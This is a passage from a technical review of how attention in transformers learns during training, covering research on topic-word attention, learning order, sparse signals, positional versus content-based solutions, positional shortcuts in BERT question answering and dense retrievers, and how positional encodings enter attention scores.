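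The identity doesn't guarantee that the embedding will grow, so Lu and colleagues assumed a fixed linear classifier with linearly independent weight vectors, one per topic, and held the fillers constant. The standard classification loss then keeps falling as $c$ moves further in the right direction, with no minimum at any finite point. The topic word's embedding and score therefore grow without limit, its attention weight approaches 1 in every sentence, and the training loss approaches zero. Lu and colleagues label the proof a sketch, and it doesn't determine how long training takes.

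### How much attention contributes

Lu and colleagues trained the model on 800 sentences and tested it on 200, using three classifiers: a fixed linear one, a trainable linear one and one with two layers. All three reached 100% test accuracy. For a random topic word, the measured scores and embedding lengths followed the identity under each classifier. With a trainable query, the score still rose with the embedding length, and the curve matched the formula more closely when the initial query was longer.

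The model didn't need attention to reach perfect accuracy. Lu and colleagues trained one version with all scores frozen, which makes it a plain average, and another with all embeddings frozen, and both also reached 100%. The full model's loss fell fastest, however, and it converged after about 1,000 passes through the data. Until then, its topic-word embedding grew faster than in the version with frozen scores, and its topic-word score grew faster than in the version with frozen embeddings. So mutual promotion does occur, but in this task it only speeds up learning that averaging could also achieve.

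The feedback can also run in reverse. If a topic word's random starting embedding points away from the direction it needs to take, the word initially helps the classifier less than the fillers do. Its score then falls, and the lower weight slows the correction of its embedding, which may even shrink. Lu and colleagues observed this mutual suppression in one run, where it was temporary. Because the topic word is much more frequent than any filler, its embedding soon turned in the right direction and its score began to rise. From about the 370th pass, the embedding grew faster than in the version with frozen scores.

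Weaker classifiers led to stronger attention. A more flexible classifier can correct more of the errors itself, so a smaller error signal reaches the attention layer, and the topic words end up with shorter embeddings and lower scores. For tasks that mostly involve picking out the right word, Lu and colleagues suggest using a simple classifier or freezing it early in training. A word's attention weight thus depends partly on what the rest of the network can do, not only on how informative the word is.

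They also tested a case in which an ordered pair of neighbouring words determined the topic. A convolutional layer combined each pair of neighbours before the attention layer, and the model reached 99.89% test accuracy. The scores of the deciding pairs again rose with the length of their combined embeddings. This suggests that the relationship can hold even when attention doesn't act directly on single words, though a model with one added layer is much simpler than a deep transformer.

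### Frequent words come first

In real text, many words are partly informative and compete for attention. Lu and colleagues studied this on the film reviews in SST2, where their models reached test accuracies of 77% and 80%. Most of the 50 highest-scoring words followed the identity closely, but some pairs of words departed from it in opposite directions.

One such pair was "best" and "powerful". "Best" appeared in 128 training sentences, of which 103 were positive, so its topic purity was 0.61. "Powerful" appeared in only 36, all of them positive, so its purity was 1. Early in training, "best" gained embedding length and attention much faster because it was more common. But updates from the 25 negative sentences opposed those from the positive ones, and its growth slowed. "Powerful" received fewer updates, but they all pointed the same way. Its embedding eventually pointed further along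 $g$ than those of its neighbours, so its score rose, while the score of "best" began to fall.

The same change took place across the training set. At first, the highest-scoring word in a sentence was usually a common one of low purity. Rarer words of higher purity later replaced these, except in sentences that had no such word or only one too rare for the model to learn. If training stops early, the model may therefore still attend to common words that are only loosely connected to the answer.

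Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, calculated the size of this early lead. In their model, each word's embedding serves as both its key and its value, and the embedding of a marker token serves as the query. They proved that one gradient step adds to each word's embedding a multiple of the direction that the output layer reads, plus a small error. The multiple is proportional to the word's signed frequency, which is its count in positive texts minus its count in negative texts, divided by the total number of tokens. If "best" and "powerful" each occur at most once per sentence, the differences in count are 78 and 36, so the first step moves "best" more than twice as far despite its lower purity.

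Wu and colleagues then held the word embeddings fixed and trained only the marker's embedding. They assumed that each text contains exactly one word that occurs with only one label, and that all its other words occur equally often with both. Then, if the direction of the marker's embedding converges, each one-label word gets the top score in at least one text, though other words may tie with it unless a further condition holds. When they trained all the parameters on IMDB and Yelp reviews, words more strongly associated with one label tended to have higher scores, in both a one-layer and a two-layer model. They note that their theory covers only how often words occur with each label, not how words depend on each other.

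### Learning what words predict, then attending to them

Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, described training as two stages. While the attention weights are still nearly uniform, the model uses how often input words and outputs occur together to learn which words predict which outputs. Attention then moves to the words that predict the correct output. Snell and colleagues studied recurrent networks with an attention layer, on translation and text classification.

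They analysed the first stage with a simplified model that averages word embeddings. At the start of training, the link between a word and an output strengthens in proportion to how far the number of times they occur together exceeds the word's average count across all outputs. Suppose "goalkeeper" appears in 100 sentences about sport and none about politics, while "yesterday" appears in 50 of each. The count for "goalkeeper" and sport is 50 above the average, so this link strengthens, while "yesterday" has no excess for either topic. With two labels, the excess is half the difference between the two counts, the quantity that determines the first step in Wu and colleagues' model.

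To test the account on real data, Snell and colleagues trained networks with attention frozen at uniform weights. For each input position, they computed the probability that such a network would give to the correct output if it attended only to that position. They then compared these probabilities with the attention weights of a normally trained network. On IMDB reviews, the position with the most attention ranked in the top 5% by this probability in 53% of cases, compared with about 5% by chance. The figure was 65% on newsgroup posts, 20% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (the source of SST2) and between 29% and 36% on three translation datasets. The networks trained with uniform attention therefore predict where attention will go far better than chance, but they often miss the exact position.

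The account also predicts when attention should fail to develop. Snell and colleagues trained a model to copy sequences that were all reorderings of the same 40 words. Every input and output contained all 40 words, so co-occurrence counts carried no information about which input word matched which output word. In 20 runs from different random starts, the model sometimes failed to learn this simple task. When each sequence used 40 words drawn from a set of 60, it succeeded every time.

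A single head could represent the solution to the harder version, so the failures came from training. Giving the model eight heads usually solved the problem. Snell and colleagues sorted starting values into good ones, from which a single head learned the task, and bad ones, from which it didn't. A model was likely to fail if all eight heads had bad starting values, but one head with good values was enough for it to learn.

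This account can break down in two ways. In a recurrent network, information about a word can spread to other positions. When a network was trained for too long with uniform attention to detect a keyword, the strongest evidence ended up at the last position, wherever the keyword was. Attention may also be hard to direct even when the model has learned what the words predict. One model learned to copy words in order in fewer than 300 training steps but always failed to output them in a fixed scrambled order, although the co-occurrence counts were equally informative.

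Attending to two words that each predict the answer poorly can work better than attending to the single word that predicts it best. In a constructed example with three possible outputs, one word gives the correct output a probability of 1/3. Two other words each give it less than 1%, because each strongly favours a different wrong output. But each also counts strongly against the wrong output that the other favours, so attending equally to both raises the probability of the correct output to about 86%.

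### What happens when attention learns first

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) asked in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* whether the order of learning matters or is incidental. In their main task, a model decides whether a string contains a particular symbol, and it must learn which symbol from labelled examples. The strings vary in length, with no upper limit. The model has one attention head and no positional encoding, and it learns one attention score and one output weight for each symbol.

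They proved that training only the attention scores or only the output weights can't bring the squared error close to zero for every possible target symbol. In a very long string, uniform attention gives a single occurrence of the target almost no weight. Lu and colleagues' version with frozen scores avoided this problem because all its sentences had the same length and each contained a topic word.

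Taking one attention step from uniform weights and then fully training the output layer also fails for some target. During the attention step, the output weights don't yet distinguish the target from other symbols, so they provide too little information about which score to raise. Taking one step on the output weights first, then one large step on the attention scores, and then training the output weights further can make the error as small as desired.

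Han and Ghoshdastidar compared training orders on six tasks, each with 50 random starts. The table gives results for three of the tasks. In the AND task, a model with four heads classifies strings by whether they contain both of two unknown symbols.

| Training order | Finding one symbol, test accuracy | AND, test accuracy | Single-location regression, test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts together | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |
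| Attention only | 50% | 94% | 0.50 |
| Output only | 86% | 75% | 0.48 |
| Attention, then output | 76% | 91% | 0.43 |
| Output, then attention | 100% | 87% | 0.28 |
| Output, attention, output | 100% | 93% | 0.01 |

The three-phase order matched ordinary training on every task except AND, where training attention alone did about as well. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that among four heads with random output weights, some may favour a target symbol by chance, which gives their attention scores a useful signal from the start. Training the output first may therefore matter less in networks with many heads, including all large language models. When Han and Ghoshdastidar trained the output and attention together, the output weights still began to separate before the attention scores on the tasks they tracked, though only slightly before on one of them.

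### Weak signals

In these tasks, each word is a distinct symbol that the model can identify without error. *Sparse-token classification* is harder because the informative tokens look almost like the fillers. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) studies sequences of $L$ noisy vectors. In positive sequences, a few randomly placed tokens also contain a fixed signal vector of strength $\theta$, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Negative sequences contain only noise.

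As sequences get longer, the best attention model can classify them perfectly if the strength $\theta$ stays above $\sqrt{2 \log L}$ by some fixed proportion, while linear classifiers need $\theta$ to grow faster than $\sqrt{L}$. For 1,000 tokens, $\sqrt{2 \log L}$ is about 3.7 and $\sqrt{L}$ is about 32. The results hold only in the limit of long sequences, so these values indicate a scale rather than exact thresholds.

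Barnfield and colleagues also analysed how a model might learn this from data. They started with the query and the output weights at zero. The first gradient step changes only the output weights, because the query has no effect while they are zero. This step turns the output weights partly towards the signal, but the zero query spreads attention evenly over all tokens, which dilutes the signal. With one signal token of strength 5, equal numbers of positive and negative sequences, and as many examples as vector dimensions, their formula gives a cosine similarity to the signal of 0.62 for 10 tokens and only 0.08 for 1,000. The second step uses these partly aligned weights to move the query. With enough examples per dimension, the query ends up almost exactly parallel to the signal. Barnfield and colleagues then trained the output layer fully on new data.

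However, a query parallel to the signal can still point in the opposite direction. Positive sequences push the query towards the signal. Negative sequences push it away, because their error falls if attention moves away from noise that resembles the signal. The balance depends on the share of positive sequences, the signal strength and the learning rates. If the negative sequences have the stronger effect, attention gives the informative tokens less weight than a plain average would. When positive sequences are in the minority, a large enough first step on the classifier's bias term prevents this, because the model then already classifies most negative sequences correctly. Even a query that points the right way doesn't help if it is too poorly aligned with the signal. The attention model can then do worse than a linear classifier, however much data the output layer receives. This failure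 lasts longer than the early suppression that Lu and colleagues observed, because the query stays fixed after its second step.

### Why attention can appear suddenly

If attention needs partly trained output weights to learn, and those weights learn slowly while attention is spread out, a model may show little progress for a long time and then improve quickly. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed this delay in a model that has to apply an unknown linear map to the last token in a sequence of $L$ random $d$-dimensional vectors. The model learns one attention score per position, regardless of content.

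Let $w$ measure how much of the linear map the model has learned, and let $a$ be the last token's lead in attention score over the others. Near the start of training,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1 + a}{\sqrt{d}\,L}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{w}{\sqrt{d}\,L}.$$

Both $a$ and $w$ start at zero, so only $w$ can move at first. Solving the equations shows that $a$ is about $w^2/2$ while both are small, the same relationship as between score and embedding length in Lu and colleagues' model. The growth of each then speeds up the growth of the other, and the loss falls sharply after a plateau. The plateau's length is proportional to $\sqrt{d}\,L$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so doubling the sequence length slightly more than doubles the training time.

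If the relevant token appears $B$ times in each sequence, uniform attention gives it $B$ times as much weight, which shortens the plateau by a factor of about $B$. Showing one particular token more often across the training set also shortens the plateau, because the model learns that token's part of the map early, and this improves attention for all other tokens.

Zucchet and colleagues then trained small two-layer transformers on a version of the task in which the relevant token's position varied and an extra feature marked it. The loss again dropped suddenly, and longer sequences again delayed the drop, though the exact rates differed from the theory. In a separate task that required looking up an earlier item in the sequence, repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times as fast. Too much repetition led to strategies that failed on data without it, such as choosing the most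 frequent item.

The model improved suddenly both when it could learn only a position and when it had to find a marked token anywhere in the sequence, so we can't tell from a sharp drop in the loss which kind of attention a model has learned. Zucchet and colleagues also caution that simpler networks without attention can improve abruptly, and that it is unclear how many of the sudden gains in large language models come from attention.

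### What a bag-of-words proof leaves open

Lu and colleagues' model receives no information about word order, so their proof can't show that a model prefers content when position also predicts the answer. The other proofs don't cover this case either. The models of Wu and colleagues and of Han and Ghoshdastidar also receive no position information, the signal tokens in Barnfield and colleagues' task are equally likely to appear at any position, and position is the only cue in Zucchet and colleagues' theory.

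Learning what words predict can also lead to attention based on word order rather than content. In Snell and colleagues' copying task, the model had to attend to the input words in order, whatever they were. Its knowledge of individual words helped it learn to do this.

With a small change to Lu and colleagues' model, attention could learn the topic word's position more than the word itself. Suppose each score also includes a trainable term for the word's position, and the topic word is always at position 2. Every training sentence updates the term for position 2, but only an eighth of the sentences update any one of the eight topic words, so the position term grows about eight times as fast as each topic word's score. When the two add up to 3, about 2.7 comes from the position and 0.3 from the word. If the topic word then moves to position 4, it keeps a score of about 0.3, and the filler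 that replaces it at position 2 gets 2.7. This calculation assumes that the two terms add up and learn at the same rate. In a transformer, word and position information usually pass through shared weight matrices, so the balance can be different.

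## When training teaches the position instead of the word

Suppose the discriminative word comes first in every training sentence. A model can then label every sentence correctly either by finding the word wherever it is or by always reading position 1. Both rules give the same training loss, so which one the model learns depends on the network and on how training proceeds. In the modified version of Lu and colleagues' model, for example, attention mostly learned the position.

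Real data usually contains exceptions to a positional pattern. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 sentences on four equally common topics, the topic word comes first. A rule that reads only the first position, and guesses if it finds a filler there, labels those 900 correctly and, on average, 25 of the other 100, for an accuracy of 92.5%. A rule that finds the word by content labels all 1,000 correctly, so only about 75 sentences favor it over the positional rule. On a test set with the same skew, the positional rule would also score 92.5%, which looks decent. On a test set where the topic word is equally likely to be at any of 21 positions, it scores about 29%.

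The exceptions push training towards content. Two theoretical studies examine when this push is strong enough, using a task in which an attention layer can learn to attend by either position or content.

### One task with two solutions

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, analysed a single attention layer whose best solution they could calculate. Each input is a sentence of $L$ random tokens, each a vector of $d$ numbers. The layer must return weighted averages of these tokens, using the weights in a target matrix:

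$$T(x) = (1-\omega)\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x\,Q_\star Q_\star^\top x^\top}{d}\right) + \omega A.$$

Row $i$ holds the weights for output $i$. The softmax part depends on the tokens' content through their components along a hidden direction $Q_\star$. The matrix $A$ is the same for every sentence, so its weights depend only on position. The number $\omega$ sets the share of the positional part, from 0 (all content) to 1 (all position).

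In the main example, sentences have two tokens and $\omega$ is 0.3. The matrix $A$ gives each token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other token. For the content part, let $h_i = x_i \cdot Q_\star/\sqrt{d}$, which typically has a magnitude of about 0.5. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is then $h_i h_j$. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0.5, token 1 has a score of 0.25 with itself and with token 2, so the softmax gives each a weight of 0.5. If $h_2$ is −0.5 instead, the scores are 0.25 and −0.25, and token 1's weight on itself rises to 0.62. After mixing in 30% of $A$, token 1's target weight on itself is 0.53 in the first case and 0.62 in the second.

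The layer trained on this task has one trainable vector $Q$, which serves as both query and key. The layer also receives a positional encoding, which adds 1 to every entry of the first token and subtracts 1 from every entry of the second. Training can turn $Q$ in two useful directions, towards $Q_\star$ or towards the positional encoding. Aligning with $Q_\star$ makes the scores depend on content. Aligning with the positional encoding adds to each token's score with itself and subtracts the same amount from its score with the other token, so the layer favours a token's own position regardless of content, much as $A$ does.

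Cui and colleagues found that each direction corresponds to a minimum of the training loss. At the *positional minimum*, $Q$ overlaps with the positional encoding but not with $Q_\star$. The reverse is true at the *semantic minimum*, their term for the content-based solution. They found no other solution with a lower loss. At the positional minimum, the tokens' content still affects the scores, but through a direction unrelated to the target.

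### Two thresholds in the amount of data

The positional minimum has the lower training loss until the number of training sentences divided by $d$, a ratio that Cui and colleagues call $\alpha$, passes a threshold $\alpha_c$, above which the semantic minimum is lower. The threshold generally rises with $\omega$, because a smaller content part is harder to detect. The positional minimum is probably lower at small $\alpha$ because the positional encoding is identical in every sentence, whereas $Q_\star$ is an unknown direction in $d$ dimensions that only shows through random tokens. The layer can't estimate that direction well from few sentences.

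Cui and colleagues compared the attention layer with a baseline that learns a single matrix of weights and applies it to every sentence. With two tokens, this matrix has only four entries, so learning it takes very little data. The best choice is the average of the target matrix, which in the example gives each token a weight of about 0.57 on itself.

In the example with $\omega = 0.3$, the attention layer had a higher test error than this baseline while it used the positional solution. Its error dropped noticeably once it used the semantic solution, and it beat the baseline above a second threshold, $\alpha_l$. In every setting Cui and colleagues tried, $\alpha_l$ was at least as large as $\alpha_c$, so attention did better than fixed positional weights only when it used content.

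This model's target is partly positional, so a layer that attends by position gets part of the task right. In the four-topic example, by contrast, the correct rule doesn't depend on position, which only happens to predict where the word is. The thresholds show that limited data can favour a positional solution, but we can't use them to estimate how many exceptions a text classifier needs.

The result also describes only the minima, not how training reaches them. Cui and colleagues started gradient descent near the positional encoding to reach the positional minimum, and at $Q_\star$ to reach the semantic one, which requires knowing the answer in advance. They also tried random starts with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, using twice as many sentences as dimensions. With $d = 100$, training could end at either minimum. At larger $d$, it reached the semantic minimum less often than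 the positional one, and in many runs it found neither.

The calculation assumes that a related algorithm converges. Cui and colleagues didn't prove this, but the calculation agreed well with experiments at $d = 1{,}000$. In further experiments they used separate query and key vectors, a trainable value matrix or correlated tokens. The switch from positional to semantic remained in each case, but separate keys and correlated tokens both increased the data required. All these models have one layer.

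### Why more data may not be enough

In *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025), Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues studied how training progresses on a similar two-token task. They assumed that each step uses a new example. The expected loss then depends only on how much the trained vector overlaps with the hidden content direction and how much it overlaps with the positional encoding.

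With many dimensions, a random start has almost no overlap with either minimum. The loss is flat there, and training leaves in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. This direction can lead to the positional minimum even when the content-based one has a lower loss. In one set of tasks, the positional part of the target gave each token a weight of 0.88 on itself. The theory predicted that training would reach the content-based minimum when $\omega$ was below about 0.64 and the positional one above that. At $\omega = 0.67$, the content-based minimum still had the lower loss, but the steepest direction pointed to the positional one.

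Arnaboldi and colleagues checked the prediction with 64 runs in 1,000 dimensions for each value of $\omega$. The share of runs that ended at the content-based minimum dropped near the predicted value of $\omega$. The drop was gradual because random differences between starting points still matter at this size, and it became sharper with more dimensions. More data would not fix the failures, because the theory already assumes unlimited data.

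A positional encoding can also speed up early training. In one of Arnaboldi and colleagues' examples, it reduced the number of steps needed to leave the flat region from order $d^3$ to order $d \log^2 d$, but it also created new local minima where training could end. Position can therefore be faster to learn than content, even if learning content would eventually give a lower loss.

### Question answering with every answer in the first sentence

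Larger networks trained on real text can learn the same kind of shortcut. *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed this with SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. Each answer is a stretch of words in the passage, and the model predicts where it starts and ends.

Ko and colleagues kept only the training questions with an answer in the first sentence, 28,263 out of 87,599. For comparison, they drew a random sample of the same size from the full set. They trained BERT on each and tested it on ordinary questions, about a third of which had answers in the first sentence. They scored it by F1, the overlap between the predicted and correct words on a scale from 0 to 100. BERT scored 85.06 after training on the random sample and 37.48 after training on first-sentence answers.

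The whole loss came from answers after the first sentence, where the skewed model scored 12.12, compared with 85.81 on first-sentence answers. XLNet, a transformer that encodes the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions, did slightly better, but its overall score still fell from 88.32 to 45.27.

The skewed training set contained enough information for BERT to do much better. When Ko and colleagues kept only the first sentence of each training passage, with the same questions and answers, BERT scored 81.18 on the full test passages. The complete passages had probably also taught BERT where answers never occur, because every sentence after the first was an example of a place to avoid. Cutting the passages to one sentence removed those examples.

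A milder skew had no visible effect. In the full training set, about 32% of answers are in the first sentence, and BERT trained on this set scored 88.68 on first-sentence answers and 88.61 on the rest. The training data therefore doesn't have to be perfectly balanced, at least for this model and task. Ko and colleagues tested no mixtures between 32% and 100%, so their results don't show how much skew it takes for the model to learn the shortcut.

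The models in these experiments are small and old by current standards, and they give their answers as positions in the passage. Ko and colleagues expected models that generate answers as text to be less affected, but they didn't test any.

### Moving the words, or making position useless

One remedy is to shuffle the sentences in each training passage, so that the sentence with the answer can appear anywhere. When Ko and colleagues did this, BERT's score rose from 37.48 to 81.90, close to the 85.06 from the random sample. But shuffling destroys the order of the argument or story, so a model can't learn to combine information across sentences in a natural text. It also leaves each word's position within its sentence unchanged. Shuffling single words would be worse, because it would change or destroy the meaning of a sentence like "The goalkeeper blamed the senator".

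A gentler method changes the position numbers and leaves the text in order. For each passage, Ko and colleagues drew 384 of BERT's 512 possible positions at random, sorted them, and assigned them to the words in sequence. The third word might get position 3 in one passage and position 5 in another. This helped only partly, perhaps because the first sentence still got the lowest numbers.

The most successful change to the training objective was an *answer prior*. During training, the method adds a bonus to the log-probability of every word in the first sentence before the softmax. This bonus already accounts for answers being in the first sentence, so the model gains little by learning that position. To reduce the loss further, it must learn which words in the sentence answer the question. At test time, the method removes the bonus and uses only the model's own probabilities.

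A fixed bonus of 1 multiplies the odds of a first-sentence word by only about 2.7. When Ko and colleagues let the model learn the strength of the bonus, it averaged 7.42, which multiplies the odds by about 1,700.

| Change to BERT's training on first-sentence answers | F1, answer in first sentence | F1, answer in later sentences | F1, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
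| Random position numbers | 80.73 | 34.63 | 50.49 |
| Answer prior, fixed strength | 87.06 | 18.73 | 42.24 |
| Answer prior, learned strength | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |

With the learned-strength prior, BERT's score on first-sentence answers fell by less than a point. XLNet's fell by about five points, but its score on later answers rose by about 61. When Ko and colleagues applied the method to the full training set, which had no harmful skew, BERT's score fell only from 88.63 to 88.44.

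The recovery was less complete on other datasets. When training answers were restricted to the first sentence, the prior raised BERT's score on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, from 27.99 to 44.50. Training on the full NewsQA set gave 69.94, though that set was larger. The method also requires someone to know in advance that position is the shortcut and to measure how often each position contains the answer.

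### Reversing the bias in search models

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, changed where the relevant text appeared in the training data and kept the amount of data nearly constant. They studied *dense retrievers*, which turn a query and each document into vectors and rank the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Earlier studies had found that these models often miss a relevant document if the relevant passage is in the middle or at the end. In widely used training data, the relevant passages are mostly near the beginning, but nobody had tested the effect of this skew by changing it directly.

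Yu and colleagues divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had a language model write queries that only one part could answer. Three other models then scored how well each part matched the query. A query stayed in the pool only if all three models scored the intended part highest by a clear margin, and 16% of the candidates passed. In a separate check by a language model, about 90% of the remaining queries had an answer in the intended part and nowhere else.

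They built four training sets from this pool, each with about 41,000 examples and the same mix of document lengths. The answer was always at the beginning of the document in one set, in the middle in another, and at the end in a third. The fourth set balanced the three positions. They trained eight models on each set, ranging from 110 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Only some of the models had a causal mask. The models also used different kinds of positional encoding, and one had no explicit encoding.

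In all eight models, the bias followed the training data. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, is typical. Yu and colleagues scored its rankings from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right document appeared nearer the top. When the answer was within the first 100 characters, the model scored 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends. When the answer came after the first 500 characters, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702, respectively.

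| Position of the answers in training | Qwen3-0.6B, mean score | Qwen3-0.6B, drop from best to worst position |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.546 | 40% |
| Middle | 0.626 | 28% |
| End | 0.556 | 41% |
| Balanced | 0.655 | 7% |

Balanced training reduced this drop by 56% to 87% compared with the worst skewed training set, across the models and three test collections designed to vary the answer's position.

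Queries for different parts of an article could also differ in style or subject, so the models might have learned something other than position. To test this, Yu and colleagues moved the same passage to different places in a document and kept the query the same. For two models with skewed training, position explained between 67% and 98% of the variation in average scores. After balanced training, it explained at most about 2%. The preferences that Qwen3-0.6B learned from English documents also appeared in six other languages, so English phrasing is an unlikely cause.

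As a further control, Yu and colleagues removed the position signal by setting BERT's positional encodings to zero and keeping them there during training. The model still retrieved documents reasonably well, but training on beginnings or ends no longer made it favour either. Without positional encodings, however, the model also loses word order, which most language tasks need.

The retriever's bias also affected the answers of a larger language model. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer questions using the top document from each version of the retriever. Answer quality dropped by 45% from the best to the worst position with the most biased retriever, and by 10% with the balanced one. The positional shortcut was in the retriever. Qwen3-8B was the same in every test, but it rarely answered correctly when the retriever hadn't found the right document.

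### What balanced data costs

Whether balancing lowers mean accuracy depends on the test set. When the tests covered different positions, balancing barely lowered it. On the collection that all eight models could process, balanced training gave the highest mean score for five of them, and the balanced versions of the other three scored within 0.007 of the best skewed version.

The results were different on three standard retrieval benchmarks where nobody had controlled the position of the evidence. Averaged over the eight models and three benchmarks, training on beginnings scored 0.393 and balanced training 0.345. The gap was largest on FEVER, which consists of factual claims to verify, where training on beginnings scored 0.491 and balanced training 0.357. In FEVER and HotpotQA (questions that require several documents), most of the evidence is near the beginning of the document. On SciFact,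 which consists of scientific claims whose evidence is more spread out, balanced training did better, scoring 0.393 against 0.351 for training on beginnings.

The four-topic example shows why the worse model can score higher on a skewed benchmark. Suppose a content-based classifier reaches 91% accuracy wherever the topic word appears. If the word comes first in 90% of test sentences, the positional rule beats it with 92.5%. If the word is equally likely at all 21 positions, the content-based classifier wins by about 62 percentage points. A developer who expects the same skew in use might reasonably accept the shortcut, but a lower average on a skewed benchmark isn't evidence that balanced training made the model worse at recognizing content.

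Balanced data also takes work to obtain. Yu and colleagues built their training sets by writing new queries for different parts of the same articles, without moving any text. This kept the documents natural but meant generating nearly three million candidates. Of the queries that passed the filter, 70% were about beginnings, 13% about middles and 17% about ends, so they had to discard most of the queries about beginnings to restore the balance.

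### When an existing bias survives

Balanced data makes a purely positional rule useless, but a weaker preference for one position can survive because it causes few errors. Suppose a head gives the discriminative word a score of 3 and each of 20 fillers a score of 0, then adds 1 to the score of whichever token is at position 1. The discriminative word gets a weight of 0.73 at position 1 and 0.48 elsewhere. If the fillers' value vectors are small, the model answers correctly in both cases, so training has little error to correct. With 200 fillers, the weights fall to 0.21 and 0.09, and the same preference may start to cause mistakes.

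Yu and colleagues found signs of such leftovers. In one test, they inserted the relevant passage at ten places in a document and measured the similarity between the document's vector and the query's. For ModernBERT-base, a recent BERT-type model, the difference in similarity between the best and worst places was 0.0215 after training on beginnings and 0.0019 after balanced training, as expected. GPT-2-medium, an older language model, preferred the last place after training on beginnings, middles or ends. Balanced training ended this preference, but the difference was still 0.0060, compared with 0.0065 to 0.0098 after skewed training. GPT-2-medium's rankings nevertheless followed the training data, so a trace in the vectors doesn't always change the results much.

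Rankings, too, could retain a preference for position after balanced training. When Yu and colleagues reversed the order of five segments in each document, all three models they tested still did somewhat better if the evidence moved to the front. The gap was 0.04 to 0.09, much smaller than the 0.19 to 0.24 after training on beginnings. Reversal also disrupts the flow of the text, so position may not explain the whole remaining gap.

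These experiments started from models with weak positional preferences. Before training, the similarity between a document's vector and those of its ten segments typically varied by no more than about 0.05, apart from a spike at the last segment in some models. Training ModernBERT-base on beginnings increased the variation to 0.26. About 41,000 examples can therefore redirect a weak preference, but the results don't show how many it would take to remove a strong one. A preference that comes from the causal mask or the positional encoding may also persist after training on balanced data, which leaves both in place.

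Large language models can also pick up a positional shortcut from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), distinguishes between shortcuts that a model acquires from the prompt's examples and preferences that it already had, such as favouring the first or last option in a multiple-choice question. If every example in the prompt has the answer in its opening sentence, varying the answer's position removes that cue, but it doesn't remove a preference that the model acquired during its original training.

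## How position enters the attention score

A model with no position information can't tell "good, not bad" from "bad, not good", so removing that information isn't a general fix for positional shortcuts. The narrower aim is for the model to still find the discriminative word when only its position changes. How easily a model can do this depends on how position enters its attention scores.

A causal mask gives language models some information about order, but it doesn't fully replace a positional encoding. Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, trained models of about 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The models without a positional encoding ended with a higher loss, and some of their training runs broke down. One difficulty is that understanding "not good" requires "good" to attend to the word just before it. Barbero, Vitvitskyi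 and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, proved that no attention head without a positional encoding can do this reliably. In a text that repeats one word, for example, all tokens have the same key, so the head can only spread its weight evenly.

### Encodings added to the embeddings

The original transformer adds a vector $p_i$ for position $i$ to the embedding $x_i$ and computes queries and keys from the sum. *CRoPE* (2026) writes the resulting score as one product. With $M = W^Q (W^K)^\top$, and without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, it expands to

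$$(x_i + p_i)\,M\,(x_j + p_j)^\top = x_i M x_j^\top + x_i M p_j^\top + p_i M x_j^\top + p_i M p_j^\top.$$

The term with two $x$'s compares the words, and the term with two $p$'s compares their positions. Through the mixed terms, a word can give higher scores to certain positions, and a position can give higher scores to certain words. All four terms share the matrix $M$, so training that improves the match between words also changes the positional terms. If the embeddings have much smaller norms than the positional vectors, the score depends almost entirely on position.

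For a classifier that reads its answer at a marker token, $i$ is fixed, so the four terms combine into a content score for each word and a position score for each position. Suppose "goalkeeper" has a content score of 3, the other words have 0, and position 2 adds 2 to the score of whichever word is there. In "The goalkeeper arrived late yesterday", "goalkeeper" gets a weight of 0.97. In "Late yesterday the goalkeeper arrived", it still gets 0.66, against 0.24 for "yesterday". But if position 2 adds 4, "yesterday" gets 0.70 in the second sentence and "goalkeeper" only 0.26.

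Suppose the discriminative word's content score exceeds every filler's by at least $D$, and the position scores differ by at most $B$. The word then gets at least $e^{D-B}$ times the weight of any filler, wherever the word appears. With $m$ fillers, the word is guaranteed at least half the total weight if $D - B$ is at least $\ln m$, which is about 3 for 20 fillers and 6.9 for 1,000. This bound applies to the first layer. In later layers, each token's vector already mixes content and position, so the score no longer splits as cleanly into a content score and a position score.

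### Rotary encodings

*Rotary positional encoding* (RoPE) adds nothing to the embeddings. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, write the score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ as

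$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_c \mu^q_c\, \mu^k_c \cos\!\big((j-i)\,\theta_c + \phi^k_c - \phi^q_c\big).$$

For each pair $c$, $\mu^q_c$ and $\mu^k_c$ are the lengths of the query and key arrows, $\phi^q_c$ and $\phi^k_c$ are their angles before rotation, and $\theta_c$ is the frequency in radians per token. Position enters the formula only through the difference $j - i$, so the scores between a sentence's words stay the same when the whole sentence moves but change when one word moves within it.

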